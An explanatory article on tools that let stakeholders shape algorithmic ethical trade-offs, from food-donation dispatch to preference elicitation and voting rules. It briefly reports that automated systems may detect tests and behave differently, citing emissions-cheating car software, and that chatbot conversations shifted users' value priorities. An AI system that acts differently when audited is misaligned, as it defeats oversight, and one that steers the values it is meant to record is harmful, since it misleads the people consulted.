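# Tools That Let People Shape the Ethical Decisions of Automated Systems at Work and in Public Life

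## What is an automated ethical decision, and where can people influence it?

An automated ethical decision is one that a computer system makes or recommends and that trades off people's interests or moral values. Such systems rank patients for transplants, schedule workers, score applicants for credit and distribute donated food. The output looks like any other ranking or assignment, so the trade-off is easy to miss.

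Suppose a grocery store in Pittsburgh has a few boxes of food close to their expiry date. It phones 412 Food Rescue, a charity that relies on volunteers to drive such food to pantries and shelters. Two pantries could take the boxes tonight, and software has to pick one. The first is two miles away, in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 10%. The second is nine miles away, in a neighbourhood where the rate is 40%. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the trade-off. If the software always picks the nearest recipient, volunteers drive less, but the food tends to stay in wealthier areas, where donors often are. If it picks by need, poorer neighbourhoods may get more food, but volunteers drive further and the charity may have to work harder to recruit them.

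A computer finds the best option quickly once someone has defined "best", which here requires an exchange rate between miles and poverty. The farther pantry adds seven miles of driving and serves an area with a poverty rate thirty percentage points higher. It comes out ahead only if a percentage point of poverty is worth more than about a quarter of a mile of driving (7 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.23). Records of past deliveries might reveal the rate at which earlier dispatchers traded one for the other, but someone would still have to decide whether to keep using that rate. Lee and colleagues argue that optimisation alone cannot settle this, because there is no fundamentally "right" balance to find.

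Changing the form of the rule only moves the judgement elsewhere. *Automating Food Drop* (2024), a paper on allocating donations among food banks, includes a benchmark rule with a cutoff of *c* miles, which somebody has to choose. The software considers every food bank that adds at most *c* miles to the driver's shortest possible trip and picks the one that has received the least so far, measured on a common scale. If *c* is zero, the nearest food bank gets the donation, and if *c* is large enough, distance stops mattering. In the Pittsburgh example, a cutoff of six miles excludes the farther pantry, while a cutoff of eight makes it eligible.

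*Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (McGregor, 2022) describes a simulator that computes policies for fighting forest fires. Its optimiser correctly finds that the best policy is to suppress every fire if the goal is to serve home owners' interests, and to let every fire burn if the goal is to serve naturalists' interests.

The **decision rule** is the procedure that assigns an output, such as who receives a donation, to every case the system may encounter. A dispatcher can decide where tonight's boxes go and reconsider tomorrow, but a rule fixes the answer in advance, even for donations no one has anticipated. A **feature** is a property of a case that the rule may take into account, such as travel distance, poverty rate or the time since a pantry last received food. Leaving a feature out is also a value judgement, because no choice of weights can then bring it back directly.

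A **stakeholder** is a person or group that the system's decisions affect or that is responsible for those decisions. The University of Washington's *Glossary* separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. The dispatchers and volunteers who use the charity's software are direct stakeholders, and the people who eat the food are indirect ones. In a **human-in-the-loop** arrangement, a person's input is a working part of an automated system, whether in setting its rule or in deciding single cases.

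### Before, during and after the decision

People can affect the most decisions before the system runs, when they can choose the features, weigh them against each other and set limits, such as the longest drive a volunteer should face. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017) drew up three quite different rules for the same charity: give to the closest recipient, hold a lottery with equal chances, or hold a lottery with better odds for recipients in greater need. Each rule reflects a recognisable idea of fairness. The rule people choose will govern every later donation, including those they would have wanted handled differently.

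The choice of whether to automate a decision at all comes even earlier, and the people affected often have no say in it. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 publications and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Several interviewees in the public sector described legislation that required agencies to use AI risk assessment tools, so the only thing left to discuss was how to use them. Delgado and colleagues suggest asking five questions about any participation exercise: why it is needed, what is on the table, who takes part, in what form, and how power is distributed. In the projects they examined, the project's owner usually answered most of these questions, including who counted as a stakeholder.

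When the system produces an output, a **human reviewer** may be able to accept, change or reject it. The food charity planned for an algorithm to recommend recipients and for a manager to select or confirm one before the call went out to volunteers. A reviewer can know things that the algorithm's features leave out. A worker at one pantry told Lee, Kim and Lizarondo that the charity's manager had once offered the pantry mangoes because it served many refugee families from Southeast Asia. A rule based on distance and poverty would have provided no basis for matching the mangoes to that pantry.

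A group can also do the review. McGregor describes software that combined reviewers' individual rankings of entries into an overall ranking for the judges of a $5 million AI prize. When a judge moved an entry up or down, the software showed how far the new order departed from the reviewers' rankings, and the judges could weigh that before deciding.

An override changes the decision in only one case. If a manager keeps overriding the software in the same direction, the charity in effect has a second, unwritten rule, and it would probably do better to change the written one.

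After the decision, people can contest the outcome or press for the rule to be changed. A pantry that keeps missing out on donations might need either remedy. If the charity's database has the pantry's address wrong, it needs the record corrected and perhaps the next delivery. If the database is accurate but the pantry objects that distance counts for too much, only new weights will help.

A rule may need revision even when no one complains. Delgado and colleagues mention a project in which a participant trained a model of their own preferences. The model would then vote for an unspecified time on how to allocate resources, even if the participant's preferences changed. Rahwan (2017) points out in *Society-in-the-Loop* that algorithms that learn from experience may also come to make trade-offs their programmers never intended.

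To contest an automated decision, people need some knowledge of what the system does. Rahwan doubts that publishing source code provides it, because discrimination often emerges only when an algorithm is run on data. He proposes that auditors test the system's behaviour instead, for instance by submitting sample job applications to a job-matching system and comparing the results. Because a system may detect a test and behave differently, as some car software did by turning on emissions controls during inspections, he also wants continuous monitoring in real use.

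### Society in the loop

Engineers have long used "human-in-the-loop" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean an operator who supervises an automated process and steps in when something goes wrong. According to Rahwan, this operator has two functions. The first is to catch errors, as when a credit-scoring system turns down an adult because of a mistyped age and a person notices the mistake from the photograph. The second is to be someone the public can hold accountable, which gives the operator a reason to prevent harm.

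People can catch a system's errors only if they agree on what counts as an error. Rahwan's easy case is a pilot watching an autopilot, where everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. An operator watching the food charity's software has no such shared goal to check against. Sending the boxes nine miles is a mistake if the goal is to spare volunteers but right if the goal is to reach the poorest, and even careful supervision can't settle which goal the operator should apply.

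Rahwan's proposal for such cases is **society-in-the-loop**, which he sums up as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. The social contract is the idea in political philosophy that authority is legitimate because the governed consent to it and can hold it to account. Applied to algorithms, it requires society to agree on how to trade values against each other, such as security against privacy or one definition of fairness against another, and on who benefits and who is made worse off. For example, a self-driving car that puts its passengers' safety first may shift risk onto pedestrians, who neither bought the car nor chose its settings. People would have to state what they expect, negotiate where they differ, have the result built into the software and check that the software follows it. Rahwan compares this loop to public feedback on legislation, which is slower than an operator's loop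 that may close within seconds.

He also explains why it mostly did not exist when he wrote. Lawyers and ethicists are skilled at recognising a violated principle but cannot always state it in a form that engineers can build, and engineers cannot always describe their system's behaviour in a form that ethicists can check.

Rahwan takes an older objection to public influence from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued that the public does not reason or investigate and that no layperson can be informed on every question of policy. Rahwan grants much of this but replies that experts still cannot dictate what a society's values should be. This reply seems right for some parts of a decision rule and weaker for others. Expertise does not settle how many miles should count as much as a point of poverty, but it does bear on whether a neighbourhood's poverty rate is a good measure of a pantry's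 need, which is partly a technical question that a pantry director or a statistician may know far more about than the public.

Rahwan reserves the term for systems with broad effects, such as millions of driverless cars or the news filters of a whole country, and treats narrow systems as a matter for ordinary supervision. But stakeholders' interests can conflict even in a small, local system, as they do at the food charity. Disagreement about the goal therefore seems a better guide than scale to whether supervision by an operator is enough.

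### Origins in workplace democracy and value sensitive design

Participatory design, the idea that people should help design the systems they will have to live with, came from the workplace. Lee and colleagues date it to Scandinavia in the 1960s, though the documented projects begin a little later. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace the field to Norway in the early 1970s, when computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give members more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Bauhaus Dessau dates that project to 1971–73 and lists successors in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975–79) and Denmark (DUE, 1977–80). According to the retrospective *Co-operative Design*, the Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated UTOPIA at the start of the 1980s.

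The researchers in these projects took conflict at work for granted. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, an account based on DEMOS and UTOPIA, they rejected the view that disputes in a company are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up, and deliberately sided with the workers. They also had agreements and laws to build on. A Norwegian collective agreement of 1975 let unions appoint "data shop stewards", and a Swedish act of 1977 required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production. But when negotiations failed, the Swedish act left the decision to the employer, which disappointed many union members who had expected democracy at work.

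Ehn also cites the researcher Åke Sandberg's observation that unions knew how to bargain over wages and hours, where demands are clear and often numerical, but their aims for the design of a computer system were vague and hard to quantify.

Value sensitive design, which *About VSD* dates to the 1990s, is an approach for designers. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines it as accounting for human values in a principled and comprehensive way throughout design, where a value is whatever a person or group considers important in life. The approach combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Conceptual work identifies who is affected and which values conflict. Empirical work uses interviews, surveys and observation to learn how people rank those values and whether they act as they say. Technical work examines how a technology supports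 some values more than others. For example, blurring a video link between offices protects privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in.

The approach considers indirect stakeholders, who at the food charity include the people who eat the food. Delgado and colleagues report the criticism that this breadth stretches participatory design to an unmanageable scale. The approach can also leave the final decisions to professionals. Lee and colleagues note that in one version for algorithms, designers interpret what stakeholders say and then make the trade-offs themselves.

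**Participatory algorithm design**, in which stakeholders help set the goals, features or trade-offs of a decision rule, draws on these traditions. The label covers very different practices. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a field without a shared set of principles, so readers cannot tell from the word "participatory" how much stakeholders got to decide.

### Tools for affected people and checklists for developers

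Many AI ethics tools are made for the people who build automated systems. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits gathered through a search in mid-2021. Technology companies were involved in creating 16 of them, and the toolkits were usually intended for developers, data scientists and designers. They contain worksheets, checklists, activity instructions and code for measuring bias, which teams apply to their own products. Many recommend consulting outsiders but offer little guidance on how, and they treat outsiders as sources or recipients of information, with no power to shape the design.

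A checklist of this kind may well lead a team to catch a problem it would have missed, but the pantry director's view affects the food charity's software only if the team asks for it and acts on it. McGregor uses the term "participation interface" for something more demanding, a system through which people can understand the interests at stake in an AI system or negotiate the trade-offs among them. One practical way to distinguish a participation interface from a checklist is to see whether an affected person's answer can change the outcome. For example, a volunteer helps shape the rule if putting less weight on distance can send the boxes to a different pantry. McGregor adds that an interface does not by itself solve the problem of who holds the power to decide.

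Some toolkits do not fit the division. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) presents a kit for people outside the development team. According to Wong and colleagues, it gives residents and community groups questions to ask policymakers and vendors about a particular automated system. The questions help them scrutinise a rule and argue against it, but the officials and the vendor still control the rule.

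## How does a tool turn one person's judgements into a rule?

A pantry director may think poverty should count for more than distance, but software cannot apply that opinion until someone turns it into numbers. **Preference elicitation** means asking people structured questions to infer what they value and how much. In a full process, someone chooses the features, the director answers questions about cases, the software fits a model to her answers and shows it to her, and she corrects whatever looks wrong.

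### Features and weights

Choosing the features comes first because they are the only information the director has about a case when answering a question. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) lists eight from the 412 Food Rescue project. Three describe the recipient's neighbourhood: food access, median household income and the poverty rate. The others are travel time from the donor, the size of the recipient organisation, the number of weeks since it last received a donation, the total donations it received over three months, and whether the donated food is a common type.

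*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a version of the project's data with seven features, leaving out the eighth, the type of food. In a simple weighted sum, the type of food would not affect which recipient is chosen, because both are being considered for the same donation. But a director who would send bread to the nearest pantry and fresh fish to the poorest one needs separate weights for each type of food.

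A **utility function** is a formula that gives each option a score from its features and their weights. The usual choice is a linear one, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Designers often first rescale the features to run from 0 to 1, so that miles and percentages can be added together. Suppose the director's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time. Recipient A has a poverty score of 0.8 and a travel score of 0.4, so its utility is 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. Recipient B, with scores of 0.3 and 0.2, has a utility of 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. Under these weights, a 0.1 increase in the poverty score justifies up to a 0.2 increase in the travel score.

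A linear function assumes that a feature counts for the same amount whatever the other features are. People don't always think that way. But if designers drop this assumption and assume only that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of features, as Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*.

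### Learning from an answer

A **pairwise comparison** shows two options and asks which should be chosen. If the director always followed her weights exactly, she would choose A over B every time. But people get tired, misread numbers or waver when two options are close, so the standard models predict the probability that she will choose A.

The **Bradley-Terry model** computes it from the difference between the two utilities:

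P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

The difference here is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. The **Thurstone-Mosteller model** assumes instead that a person's impression of each option is normally distributed around the option's true utility. If the two impressions are independent and each has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2. The probability is then Φ(0.8 / √2) ≈ 0.71, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

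Both the size of the weights and their ratio matter in both models. A director with weights of 4 and −2 has the same priorities, but Bradley-Terry gives her a probability of 0.83 of choosing A. Larger weights describe someone who applies her priorities more consistently.

To fit the weights, the software codes each comparison as the difference between the two lists of features, here 0.5 for poverty and 0.2 for travel time, and records which option the person chose. It then looks for the weights that make all of the person's answers together as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. One common way to find them is to start from a guess and adjust it in small steps:

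new weight = old weight + step size × (answer − predicted probability) × feature difference

The answer is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if she chose B. Suppose the director chooses B, although the model predicted A. With a step size of 1, the poverty weight changes by −0.69 × 0.5 and falls from 2 to about 1.66. The travel weight changes by −0.69 × 0.2 and goes from −1 to about −1.14. The model now gives poverty less weight and penalizes travel more, and its predicted probability that she would choose A drops from 0.69 to 0.65. If she had chosen A, the weights would have moved less than half as far, to about 2.16 and −0.94.

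*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) replaces an older update rule, the structured perceptron, with maximum likelihood. The perceptron changes the weights only after a wrong prediction, and it makes the same change whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided. With maximum likelihood, the change depends on how certain the model was, and the model also learns a little from answers that confirm its prediction.

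A model based on only a few answers is prone to error. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Participants in that data made about 14 comparisons each. Many of the food charity's stakeholders made as many as 100, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. A kidney-allocation dataset in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* has about 400 answers per respondent, probably more than most volunteers would give.

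### Choosing the next question

Active elicitation reduces the number of questions by using the answers so far to pick the next one. In its simplest form, it tries to pick the question that will rule out the most remaining possible weights.

Suppose there are only two features, poverty and travel, and their weights add up to 1 in size. A single number *s*, the share that goes to poverty, then describes the director's priorities. Before any questions, *s* could be anything from 0 to 1. Choosing A over B means accepting 0.2 more travel for 0.5 more poverty, which makes sense only if *s* is above 2/7, or about 0.29, so that answer rules out every lower value. The middle of the remaining range is about 0.64, so the best next question compares two pantries that a person with exactly that share would rate equally, such as one that scores 0.2 higher on poverty and 0.36 higher on travel than the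 other. Either answer removes half of the remaining range, and ten such questions would narrow the original range about a thousandfold.

In a random question, one pantry might be both poorer and closer than the other. Nearly everyone would choose it, so the software would learn almost nothing from the answer.

With more features, the weights that are still possible form a many-sided region instead of a line, and each answer rules out part of it. A good question divides the region close to the middle. The heart transplant algorithm of Zilberstein and colleagues starts this way and needed about 40 questions per person for six features.

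The questions that most narrow the range of possible weights are often the hardest to answer reliably. The director's share is 2/3, only slightly above 0.64, so the second question is almost a tie for her. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she has only a 0.51 probability of answering in line with her weights. If the software treated every answer as certain, one mistaken answer could permanently rule out her true weights, and two contradictory answers could rule out every possible set of weights.

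Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method that tolerates inconsistent answers. It keeps any set of weights that fits a person's answers within an allowance for inconsistency, which grows with the number of answers. The software chooses each question to help it recommend a policy that scores well even under the least favourable weights still possible, rather than to determine the exact weights. It therefore doesn't need to distinguish between sets of weights that lead to the same recommendation.

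The experiment concerned policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Johnston and colleagues used British data to simulate 25 policies and described each by 16 features, such as life-years saved and the survival rate in each of six age groups. They recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 193 after removing careless and repeated responses. Each participant answered ten questions selected by the algorithm and ten selected at random. The two sets came in random order, with unrelated puzzles in between. The researchers had computed the algorithm's next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers, so participants did not have to wait for it.

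The software then recommended one policy from each set of ten answers, and participants chose between the two. About a fifth were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were identical. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy based on the active questions and 61 preferred the one based on random questions, which Johnston and colleagues report as a 21% advantage. Active selection helped, but it was not essential to the tool's usefulness, since random questions still led to the preferred policy in about four cases out of ten. The participants were online workers imagining themselves as hospital staff, though about half said they worked in healthcare.

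### Showing the model to the person

A tool can build a **learned model**, which uses machine learning to infer the weights from a person's answers, or an **explicit-rule model**, in which the person states the weights or rules directly. Both can produce the same formula. At 412 Food Rescue, participants built one of each and chose between them.

An explicit rule is easy to inspect. The director who typed in 2 and −1 knows where the numbers came from and can change one without touching the other. She can also write a rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as never sending a volunteer more than ten miles. But she has to know that poverty deserves exactly twice the weight of travel, and few people think about their values in ratios. Johnston and colleagues note general agreement that people find it difficult to say how strong a preference is but can reliably say which of two things they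 prefer. A learned model needs only the second kind of judgement, but its weights may reflect the director's tiredness, or her habit of looking at the first row of the table, as much as anything she believes.

The same person may therefore get different weights under different methods. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) addresses this by using four methods with each participant. Participants typed in weights, rated each objective on a scale, compared the names of objectives in pairs, and compared routes that were each optimal for one objective. The software combined the four results into a range for each weight. A wide range shows the designer that the person's apparent values depend on the method used.

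People can also correct a model after seeing the consequences of their weights. In the wildfire software that McGregor describes, users change the rewards attached to different outcomes. The program then computes a new firefighting policy, shows what would happen under it over time, and saves past settings so that users can return to them. McGregor justifies this design on the grounds that most people do not know what their interests look like as a formula. Someone who gives timber a high value, for example, may discover what that implies only when they see the resulting forest.

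Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to fairness in loan decisions. Their prototype let people without technical training see why a model made a prediction and change the weights on its features. Users of such a tool start from someone else's model and change what seems unfair, whereas the pantry director starts from her own answers. Starting from an existing model takes less effort, but users inherit its list of features and may only change weights that look obviously wrong.

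Adjusting weights by hand has its own risk. If the director raises the weight on poverty until her pantry wins a donation it had lost, she also changes the rule for every other donation. Showing her several other donations that would now go elsewhere would help. It probably makes sense to use both methods, first drafting the weights from comparisons and then correcting them by hand.

### Eliciting values in conversation

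All of these tools depend on features that somebody chose in advance. A language model could in principle take into account whatever a director mentions in conversation, such as that a pantry's freezer broke last week.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people in writing for five minutes. In one version it invented borderline cases for the person to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open-ended ones. GPT-4 then used the transcript to estimate how likely the person was to say yes to new cases. The experiment had 388 participants and covered three domains, including a moral one about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The researchers compared the conversations with alternatives such as having participants write a short paragraph about their preferences. Across the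 domains, the conversations were often more informative than what people wrote unprompted, and participants said the conversations took less effort. However, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) report in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* that the gain in the moral domain was not significant.

Su and colleagues tested whether a much longer conversation would do better. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten questions on topics from psychology and three to five follow-ups based on each person's answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices from the transcripts. It was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for guessing the other participants' most common answer. The margin of error rules out the possibility that the interview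 improved accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had a different language model review 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. No human checked these labels, although a second language model mostly agreed with them. The interviews did reveal something about the participants, since adding the follow-up questions raised GPT-5's success at identifying their personality types from 33% to 54%. But people had talked about their fears and how they cope, which is somewhat relevant to almost any dilemma but rarely determines what someone chooses.

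Su and colleagues recommend asking about concrete trade-offs that resemble the decisions to be predicted. Pairwise comparisons already do this. However, the 90% accuracy at the food charity doesn't show how much better they are, because the questions there had two options and most of the dilemmas had three to five.

Zilberstein and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving language models 13 people's answers to pairwise questions, along with the explanations those people wrote. On ten further answers from each person, the best language model predicted 79.2% correctly, and the linear model, which ignored the explanations, predicted 82.3%. The difference was four answers out of 130, too small to show that the linear model is better, but the explanations gave the language models no visible advantage.

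People can also judge whether a conversation has captured their values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model chatted with participants and then inferred their scores on a standard set of values. Participants compared a chart of these scores with one from an established questionnaire, without knowing which was which, and 75% preferred the questionnaire's chart. The language model did worse on values that did not come up in conversation, but better on some items that people found ambiguous in the questionnaire.

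A conversation may also change the values it is supposed to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. An interviewer that only asks questions might have less influence than these chatbots, which acted as thinking partners. But a tool that records someone's values at the end of a chat should at least ask again on another day.

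### Allot, an instrument for humanitarian aid

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes Allot, a questionnaire that asks people how to divide limited humanitarian aid. It is available in six languages, and a session has 27 core dilemmas and takes about forty minutes. Participants answer from an assigned role. The possible recipients have names and short histories, and the budget never covers all of them. Depending on the dilemma, a participant may choose one recipient or group, split the money, refuse every option, or skip the question and give a reason.

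Allot also collects information that a plain series of comparisons would not. It presents the same dilemma in different ways while keeping the numbers the same, which separates the effect of the presentation from the effect of the trade-off. It changes the conditions partway through so that researchers can see how people revise their decisions. It also records how long each decision took and how confident the participant felt.

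The software scores every option on seven criteria. Participants see how their choices break down by criterion only after their last decision. Nowak is withholding the names of the criteria until August 2030, because participants who knew the scoring might answer differently. Until then, outsiders cannot debate whether these are the right criteria.

The AllotNet model is meant to learn from the answers. It extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options with the conditional logit, in which the probability of choosing an option is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all the options. AllotNet has eight sets of weights, compared with one in a simple model, and blends them according to details such as the participant's language, country and assigned role. One feature measures how close a recipient's identity is to the participant's own, so the model can learn participants' favouritism towards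 their own group. For operational decisions, Nowak sets the weights on group membership to zero. He argues that no one could prove the bias had been removed if the model had never represented it.

AllotNet has not been trained on any real answers. Before the launch, Allot had collected 206 responses from 12 people, only six of whom finished, and Nowak treats these as internal testing. He validated the model on a synthetic population instead. He set the weights for eight invented moral types, generated 5.6 million sessions from them and checked whether AllotNet could recover the weights without seeing them. It ranked the criteria in the correct order and passed all sixteen checks, though Nowak says two of the checks are weaker than their titles suggest.

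This is good evidence that the fitting procedure works on people who choose by a weighted sum with some random noise, because the simulated people mostly chose that way, but it cannot show that real people do so. The real study will also be far smaller, with several thousand comparisons for each subgroup, compared with 98 million usable choices in the synthetic data. Nowak plans to compare AllotNet at this smaller scale with an established statistical method for small samples.

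To apply the weights to real households, the system needs each household's scores on the seven criteria, which come from an explicit rule that aid workers can read and dispute. Nowak points out that the way the system uses these scores puts larger households at a disadvantage. Closing the same share of a household's shortfall earns the same score whether it has two members or eight, but it costs more for eight, and the planner looks for the most value per dollar. Participants' answers cannot correct this, because AllotNet does not learn a weight for household size.

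## How are many people's judgements combined into one decision?

One option is to let each person decide separately instead of combining their judgements. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes giving self-driving cars a control that lets the user, rather than the manufacturer, choose whom the car protects in an unavoidable crash. At one end of the control's range, the car puts its passengers first. At the other end it puts the people outside first, and in the middle it counts everyone equally.

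Gogoll and Müller (2017) argued in *Autonomous Cars* for one mandatory setting, because personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Suppose that every emergency forces a car to sacrifice either its one passenger or three people in its path. If all cars minimise deaths, each emergency kills one person. An owner who switches to self-protection no longer risks being sacrificed by their own car, whatever other owners have chosen, so every owner has a reason to switch. Once all owners have switched, each emergency kills three people and the average person's risk has tripled.

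The argument depends on the assumptions that protecting passengers usually kills more people than it saves, and that people face similar risks from one another's cars. Whatever its merits for cars, a personal setting makes sense only when each decision clearly belongs to one person. The food charity has to choose which of two pantries gets a donation, so the same rule has to apply to people who disagree about it.

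### Virtual democracy

In a **virtual democracy**, a model of each person, fitted to their earlier answers, votes on each new case in their place. This lets a charity, for example, decide on each delivery immediately instead of phoning dozens of people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Noothigattu and colleagues, applied the idea to self-driving cars, using 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

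Each visitor's session contained 13 crash dilemmas. The researchers described every outcome by 23 features: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, the number of each of 20 character types (such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog), and the total number of victims. They fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each visitor's answers, then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into one summary model. In an emergency, if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter, it would score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

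The averaging happens in advance because a car has only a split second to decide. This means that no individual's model votes at the moment of the crash. To justify using one formula in place of an election, Noothigattu and colleagues introduced a property called **swap-dominance**. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that puts A above B, at least as many people hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Suppose people rank three options as follows:

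| Ranking with A above B | Share of people | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | B, A, C | 20% |
| A, C, B | 15% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 15% | C, B, A | 10% |

A is ahead in every row, so it swap-dominates B. A voting rule that treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings, cannot pick B without also picking A. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in the summary model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. Most of the familiar voting rules therefore make that option a winner, so the designer does not have to choose among these rules.

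The voting rules could still disagree if the population is split into camps. A single model describes people scattered around one set of priorities. A mixture of several models would describe a split population better, but the researchers acknowledge that their result would not cover a mixture.

They also tested how often the averaging changed the decision. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a vote among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures don't measure whether the individual models predicted people's choices correctly, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the test cases.

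The models of individual voters may well be less reliable than the step that combines them. In simulations where the researchers knew the voters' true weights, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct group winner 84.3% of the time with ten features and 74.6% of the time with twenty. Moral Machine visitors made fewer than half as many comparisons on average, and those comparisons involved 23 features. Later work, which Noothigattu and colleagues cite, improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each model also learns from other people's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their own system as a proof of concept, and they tested it on stored survey answers, not in cars.

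### The Borda rule

If the individual models vote, the system needs an **aggregation rule**, a method that combines several people's rankings or weights into one decision. The **Borda rule** gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and the option with the most points wins. 412 Food Rescue used this rule and gave different groups of stakeholders different voting weights.

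Suppose five models vote on three pantries. Three models rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pantry | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins, although A has the most first-place votes and would beat B by three votes to two in a direct contest. All five people rank B first or second, while two rank A last.

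The result also depends on pantry C, which has no chance of winning. If C closes for the day, A beats B by 3 points to 2. B would then lose the donation because another pantry closed, which would be hard to explain to B's director. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal can't happen when the Borda rule is applied to their single summary model, but it can happen when the rule is applied to separate models of people who disagree.

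In a virtual democracy, Borda has the advantage of tolerating mistakes in the learned models. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for voting rules that are likely to give the same result on imperfect predictions of people's preferences as on their true preferences. They proved that Borda is robust in this sense and that the large family of rules that follow pairwise majorities is not.

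The pantry example suggests why. A model is more likely to reverse two options that a person ranks next to each other than two that the person ranks far apart. Suppose the models get neighbouring pairs wrong 30% of the time and pairs two places apart 15% of the time. In a large group with the same split as above, 60% of people rank A one place above B and 40% rank B two places above A. The share of models that put A above B will be about 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 48%. A majority vote based on the models would therefore pick B even though most people prefer A, and adding more people would not correct the error. Borda picks B whether it uses the people's own rankings or the models' predictions, because it gives more weight to a large gap than to a narrow one. Prediction errors can still change the Borda winner when two options' scores are nearly tied.

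### Survey answers and moral truth

Even an accurate count of people's opinions may be the wrong basis for a decision. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticises researchers who judge whether a machine acts ethically by comparing its choices with survey answers. Such a test measures how closely the machine matches average opinion, so it uses survey data as a substitute for moral facts.

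He considers dilemmas especially unsuitable for this purpose because philosophers design them to have no clear answer. In the trolley problem, for instance, it seems permissible to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the same five. Philosophers try to explain this difference, for example by proposing that a duty not to harm outweighs a duty to help. Counting how many people would pull the switch does not explain it.

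An anti-realist, who holds that there are no objective moral facts, could reply that social acceptability is the best target available. LaCroix grants that the survey would then be the right tool. He objects that researchers often present their results as findings about ethics when they have measured opinion.

Noothigattu and colleagues offer a more practical defence of voting. Philosophers have argued over moral principles for centuries without agreeing, and designers have to give the machine some instruction in the meantime. Engineers could add ethical or legal principles over time and use the vote only for cases those principles do not cover. The researchers also cite Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that combining many people's views may give morally better results than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

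Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. A prejudice that most respondents share remains after averaging. The Moral Machine's questions covered victims' gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues themselves call contentious. Its respondents were whoever happened to visit the site, and LaCroix notes that surveys of this kind overrepresent people with easy internet access.

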